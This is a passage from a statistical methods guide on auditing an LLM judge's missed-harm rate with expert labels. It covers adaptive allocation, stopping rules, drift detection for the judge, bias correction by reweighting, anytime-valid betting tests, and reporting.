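3. **Fit the model** to all the labels collected so far.
4. **Check the fit**, using the over-pooling checks and at least one alternative prior.
5. **Score the cells.** The analyst calculates what a batch of labels would be worth in each cell, after setting aside labels for any cell below its minimum.
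6. **Draw the outputs** at random within the chosen cells and verdict groups, and record the chance each output had of being chosen.
7. **Label the batch** without showing experts the judge's verdict.
8. **Refit the model** and return to step 4, until the stopping rule applies.

Hiding the judge's verdict from experts matters because people tend to agree with a suggestion they have just seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted towards a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. The study did not test domain experts, who may be less influenced. If experts leaned towards the judge's "harmless" verdicts, they would overlook the harm the judge missed, which is what they are there to find. Experts can also infer the verdict if a batch contains only outputs the judge passed, so each batch should include some flagged ones.

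### Pilot size, batch size and delays

Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the budget for their pilot, or two labels per stratum if that was more. TS-Neyman also starts with at least two per stratum. Both are workable starting points, but neither has been proven optimal. With 100 cells, labeling two flagged and two passed outputs from each would take 400 labels. If the budget can't cover that, the analyst can run the pilot by prompt domain and rely on the pooled model for the cells within each domain.

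Some methods use no pilot. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, argue that Neyman allocation is usually infeasible when monitoring a deployed model, because estimating the variance in each stratum would take many labels. They divide a single batch in proportion to stratum size.

Small batches let the analyst react sooner, but each one requires a new fit and another round of expert time. Under the detection rule, batches must also be large enough to change a decision. After 12 harmless labels on laboratory questions, for example, the best batch size was eight.

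If experts are slow, the analyst may have to plan a batch before the previous one is back. The calculation should then include the pending labels. In the three-cell example, the first 20 laboratory labels lower the expected loss by 0.74, but the next nine lower it by only 0.08. An analyst who forgets that 20 labels are pending will greatly overvalue the next nine.

Late labels can also distort the results, because difficult outputs take longer to judge and may be harmful more often than easy ones. Waiting for the whole batch is safer than refitting the model with only the labels that have arrived.

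### Second labels

Budgets are usually too small for two experts to read everything. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that earlier work by Dorner and Hardt shows that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests using more annotators on items likely to divide opinion and fewer on items with strong consensus.

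When harm is rare, the outputs the first expert called harmful most need a second reader. Suppose 1% of passed outputs are harmful, and experts wrongly call 1% of harmless outputs harmful. The measured rate would be about 2%, and half of the harmful labels would be wrong. Checking every harmful label takes little time because there are so few. Experts should also reread a random sample of the outputs labeled harmless, because correcting harmful labels alone can only lower the measured harm rate.

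Analysts who want to generalise beyond their particular experts need more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for how each rater behaves across items. On a toxicity dataset, doing so raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20.

### When the judge or the traffic changes

If only the traffic shares change, the analyst can update the weights without new labels. Suppose laboratory questions grew from 2% to 6% of passed outputs and everyday chat fell from 80% to 76%. If the rate in each cell stayed the same, the overall missed-harm rate would rise from 1.35% to 1.51%. But people may also start asking different questions within a cell, so each cell still needs some new labels.

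A new version of the judge changes which outputs it flags, but the expert labels remain valid because they describe the outputs, not the judge. The analyst can run the new judge on the labelled outputs and sort them again into flagged and passed, weighting each one to account for how likely the original sampling was to select it. A new version of the model under evaluation is a bigger problem because it produces different outputs, so Fiedler's warning about reusing a judge's accuracy estimates applies.

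Providers sometimes change a judge without announcing it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends pinning the model version and keeping a fixed audit set with known labels. The analyst reruns the judge on this set after every change, and pauses or rolls back if reliability falls materially.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous test. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items. A change in the product can't affect these items, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. The test detected a silent change of judge version in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the test correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another.

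A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new observation. On the same data, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li also found that a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did.

### What adaptive choice does to a posterior

A Bayesian posterior can ignore how the analyst chose the labels, under certain conditions. The probability of everything the analyst observed has two parts:

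(chance of each choice, given the earlier labels) × (chance of each label, given the rate in its cell)

Only the second part depends on the unknown harm rates, so the first cancels out of the posterior. If *h* of the *n* labels in a cell are harmful, the posterior for its rate *r* is proportional to the prior times *r*^h (1 − *r*)^(n − h), regardless of why the analyst collected *n* labels. Chipeta and colleagues give this argument for disease surveys. *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman* (2015) connects it to Rubin's 1976 result on missing data, which lets an analyst ignore why values are missing if the reason depends only on observed data.

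The first condition is therefore that every choice depends only on recorded data. This fails if someone adds an output because it looks alarming, if experts skip outputs they find difficult, or if the analyst picks the outputs on which the judge was least confident but models them as random draws from the cell. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) states the condition formally: given the current choice and the quantity of interest, the new result must not depend on the earlier history.

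The second condition is that the model is right, including its prior. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) explains that posterior odds stay accurate under any stopping rule, but only on average over the prior. For example, the chance that laboratory questions exceed the 10% limit is capped at 5%. If the prior is right, at most 5% of the domains that meet this cap are failing, whenever labelling stops. But this doesn't limit the chance that a particular failing domain meets the cap. A domain with a missed-harm rate of 12% would meet it within its first 42 labels 34% of the time, if experts kept labelling until then.

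A wrong prior removes even the average guarantee. If half of such domains have a true rate of 2% and half have a true rate of 12%, about 26% of the domains that met the cap would be failing. A fixed sample of ten labels would give 25%, so nearly all of this error comes from the prior rather than from stopping early. Stopping early can matter more in other settings. In the simulated t-tests in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), a mismatch between the prior and the truth caused some error with fixed sample sizes and much more when the analyst could stop early.

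More data eventually corrects a wrong prior. In *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, Du, Nair and Janson (2025) prove that this holds under adaptive sampling as long as every group keeps receiving labels. They warn that the correction can be very slow, because efficient algorithms rarely sample some groups. They also identify cases in which posterior intervals contain the true value less often than they should, even after the prior has stopped mattering.

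### Why simple averages are biased

The average of all labels is the least reliable estimate, because it weights each cell by how many labels it received instead of by its traffic. Suppose experts label 30 chat outputs, one medical answer and 29 laboratory answers, as in the plan with a minimum for laboratory questions. If the estimated rates are correct, experts will on average label 3.0% of these outputs harmful, more than twice the true overall rate of 1.35%.

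The average within a single cell can also be biased downward, because both allocation rules tend to send more labels to cells where experts have already found harm. A cell whose first labels happen to show no harm gets fewer labels afterwards, so its average stays too low, while further labels correct an average that starts too high. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) describes this mechanism for algorithms that favour groups with high averages. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of this bias for standard algorithms.

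For example, suppose 5% of the outputs in a cell are harmful. Experts label ten outputs, stop if all are harmless and otherwise label 20 more. Over many repetitions, the share labeled harmful would average 3.0%.

The bias can also be positive. If experts labelled the same cell until they found one harmful output, the average share would be 15.8%. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that positive bias can occur when the data determine when to stop and which group to report.

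Picking the worst-looking cell causes a similar problem. If 50 cells all have a true rate of 2% and experts label 30 outputs in each, there is a 67% chance that at least one cell shows a rate of 10% or more. The hierarchical model already pulls extreme estimates towards the rest. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) reviews the argument that a posterior is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity in advance or after seeing the data. The argument holds if the cells' rates are independent draws from the assumed distribution, but the paper describes other cases in which selection affects the result.

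### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction is to weight each cell's average by its traffic share. This removes the distortion from labelling some cells more heavily than others, but not the bias within cells, because the number of labels in each cell still depends on earlier results.

Reweighting by selection probability can remove both. If an output had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being labelled, it stands for 10,000 outputs:

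harm rate = (1 / number of outputs) × sum of (label / selection probability)

A label here is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines weights of this kind with easily obtained predictions to reduce the estimate's variance without biasing it.

Every output must have some chance of selection, but the variance and detection rules limit selection to one cell. The analyst can fix this by drawing a fifth of each batch at random from all traffic. No label then has more than five times the weight it would have under purely random sampling.

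Reweighting can be inefficient when the selection probabilities are poorly chosen. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro addressed this by combining reweighting with strata. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, reweighting alone was slightly worse than random sampling, while random sampling had a mean squared error 1.65 times that of the combined method. With 100 labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random sampling had about nine times the error of the combined method. But on another set of digits, reweighting alone was better than the combined method.

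Complicated selection probabilities may also bring little benefit. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) gives error guarantees that hold at any time during sampling. According to Li's summary of the paper, choosing items by uncertainty is no better in the long run than sampling at a constant rate.

The most transparent remedy is a random sample kept apart from the targeted labels. The analyst fixes its size in advance and estimates the harm rate from it alone. The pilot can serve as this sample, since its results can't have influenced which outputs were chosen for it. With 200 randomly chosen passed outputs, the standard error of the overall missed-harm rate would be about 0.8 percentage points. That is too imprecise to replace the model's estimate, but it would reveal a large error in it.

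### How hard it is to beat proportional sampling

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on how adaptive labelling performs with real human verdicts. Their baseline was the proportional sampling described earlier, with ten strata defined by the judge's score.

This baseline left little room for improvement. After stratification, the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores lowered the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3%, even when the researchers calculated it from all the human labels. They also tested RobustASI, a published method that uses the judge's uncertainty and a pilot to pick individual items. It beat uniform sampling within its own procedure for 18 of 19 question-answering systems but beat the proportional baseline for only four. A comparison with plain random sampling can therefore make an adaptive method look much more useful than it is.

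The researchers next tested whether a pilot could improve each stratum's quota, the number of labels it receives. They compared three ways of using the pilot labels in the final estimate. Pooling, which averages all the labels within a stratum, usually had the lowest error but introduced a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points. The two unbiased methods often had larger errors because they used the labels less efficiently.

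The table shows the results with pooling for the 19 question-answering systems. Score-based quotas, described earlier, depend only on the judge's probabilities, while learned quotas use the differences between the judge and people in the pilot.

| Quotas after the pilot | Systems with lower error than under score-based quotas | How often 95% intervals contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | – | 93.75–95.08% |
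| Learned | 0 of 19 | 75.24–91.22% |
| Halfway between learned and proportional | 8 of 19 | 92.17–94.02% |
| Halfway between learned and score-based | 17 of 19 | 88.09–93.54% |

Learned quotas did worse than score-based ones for every system. Averaging the two typically lowered the error by about 7%, but it helped in only one of the eight preference comparisons. Score-based quotas are still vulnerable to the judge's overconfidence.

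The intervals failed because pooling shifted the estimates away from the true value and because small strata often made the uncertainty look too small. Even when the estimate and its variance estimate were both unbiased, intervals from learned quotas contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The variance estimates were right on average, but only because a few very large ones offset many that were too small.

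A more precise average didn't always lead to a better decision. Score-based quotas without a pilot had lowered the error for most systems, but with 250 labels per system they identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional quotas.

These experiments used ordinary confidence intervals, not posteriors from a hierarchical model, so their coverage figures don't apply directly to such a model. An analyst can run a similar check by simulating the whole labelling procedure many times with known harm rates, including some that don't match the prior. If the 95% intervals contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time, they are too narrow to report.

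### A test that allows adaptive sampling and stopping

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that remains valid however the analyst chooses subgroups and whenever the analyst stops. It tests the hypothesis that no subgroup above a minimum size performs below a set threshold. For missed harm, the hypothesis is that no sufficiently large group of passed outputs has a missed-harm rate above the limit.

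The test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. The analyst starts with a score of 1, chooses a subgroup using the results so far, and draws an output from it at random. The expert's label then multiplies the score by

probability of the label if the subgroup is failing / probability of the label at the limit

Suppose the limit is 10% and the analyst bets on a rate of 20%. A harmful label multiplies the score by 0.20/0.10, or 2. A harmless label multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.89 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate the score tends to shrink.

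When no subgroup is failing, the chance that the score ever reaches 20, causing a false alarm, is at most 5%, so the analyst can check after every label and declare a failure as soon as the score gets there. If eight of 30 labels were harmful, the score would be about 19, and if nine were, it would be about 43. Reaching 20 would take roughly 70 labels if the true rate in the chosen cell were 20%, and about ten if it were 50%.

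The risk of a false alarm is guaranteed to stay below 5% even if the hierarchical model sends labels to the wrong cells, but the test may then miss a failure. The minimum subgroup size needs attention. Zhou and colleagues set it at 5% of the data in their experiments, which would exclude laboratory questions because they make up only 2% of passed outputs. A single running score shows that some subgroup is failing, but not which one.

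Betting on a fixed rate is inefficient when the true rate is unknown. The strongest version of the test estimates which rate to bet on from the results so far, and splits its initial stake across different starting times in case the search takes a while to find a failure.

The researchers tested this on 448 graduate-level science questions, using simulated accuracy with a hidden failure in chemistry. An adaptive search detected the failure more often than sampling plans fixed in advance. A search given the failure's location in advance could establish the failure with as few as 15 to 25 labels. When there was no failure, every method passed the system at a high rate.

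They also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing needs, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive search wasn't given the categories' accuracy, but it came to sample the weak ones more often. The strongest version of the test again detected failure most often.

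A second test runs alongside the first and determines whether the system has passed the audit. It tests the claim that the search will settle on a failing subgroup within a set number of labels. If the test rejects that claim, the system passes. The researchers prove that no valid test can reliably reject the claim before that number of labels is reached.

A pass means only that this search, at some point after that number, was still sampling a subgroup that met the threshold. In the experiments with a hidden failure, searches with weak sampling plans often missed it and passed the system. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels set for the search grows, a pass implies that no subgroup is failing, but only if the search is certain to find any failure eventually. No one can confirm that for a search of a few dozen labels. A developer who reports that a system passed should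 therefore also describe how the search worked.

### When to stop

The right stopping rule depends on the aim.

| Aim | Stop when | Three-cell example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall harm rate | The standard deviation reaches its target | About 200 more labels for 0.50 points, or 1,700 for 0.25 |
| Decide about one domain | Its chance of failing falls below the cap or is high enough to restrict it, or the cell reaches its maximum number of labels | Ten harmless laboratory labels for a cap of 5% |
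| Search all domains for failures | No batch of any size is worth its cost | Depends on the cost of a label |
| Prove that some domain is failing | The betting score reaches 20 | About 70 labels if the rate in the chosen cell is 20% |

The first rule is less reliable when harm is rare, because a run of harmless labels lowers both the estimated rate and its apparent uncertainty. After 100 more chat labels, the standard deviation for that cell would be 0.47 points if none were harmful and 0.74 if three were. An analyst who stops on reaching a target is therefore more likely to stop when the estimate is too low. It is safer to calculate the number of labels after the pilot and keep to it.

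For the search, the developer has to express the cost of a label on the same scale as the losses. After 12 harmless laboratory labels, the best batch lowered the expected loss by 0.0062 per label. Experts should read that batch of eight if a label costs 0.005, but stop if it costs 0.01.

A developer with both aims continues until both rules are satisfied or the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, any cell that hasn't met its rule remains undecided.

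### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge how much of the result comes from labels and how much from assumptions. A report should include:

- the number of labels in each cell, divided into flagged and passed outputs, and how many were harmful
- the limit for each domain and the costs of the two mistakes, with the date the developer set them
- the priors, and how the main conclusions change under at least one alternative
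- the allocation rule, the size of the pilot and of each batch, and any selection probabilities
- the stopping rule, and whether labelling ended because of it or because the budget ran out
- the versions of the judge and the evaluated model, and the period the traffic covers
- how often experts disagreed on outputs that more than one of them labelled
- the estimate from the random sample alone, next to the model's estimate
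- the share of each cell's information that comes from other cells

For example, suppose experts added 30 chat labels, one medical label and 29 laboratory labels, and all 60 were harmless. With the pooled prior used earlier, the report for passed outputs would include this table:

| Cell | Expert labels | Harmful | Estimated missed-harm rate | Chance of being over 10% | Information from other cells |
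|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyday chat | 215 | 1 | 0.9% | almost 0 | 7% |
| B, medical advice | 66 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 19% |
| C, laboratory questions | 34 | 0 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 31% |

A cell that gets more than half of its information from other cells should appear as unexamined, even if its estimated rate is low. Laboratory questions would have appeared as unexamined after the pilot, when 75% of their information came from other cells. The chance that they are now over the limit is 0.6%, and it would be 2.5% under a flat prior, so the developer would leave them unrestricted in either case.
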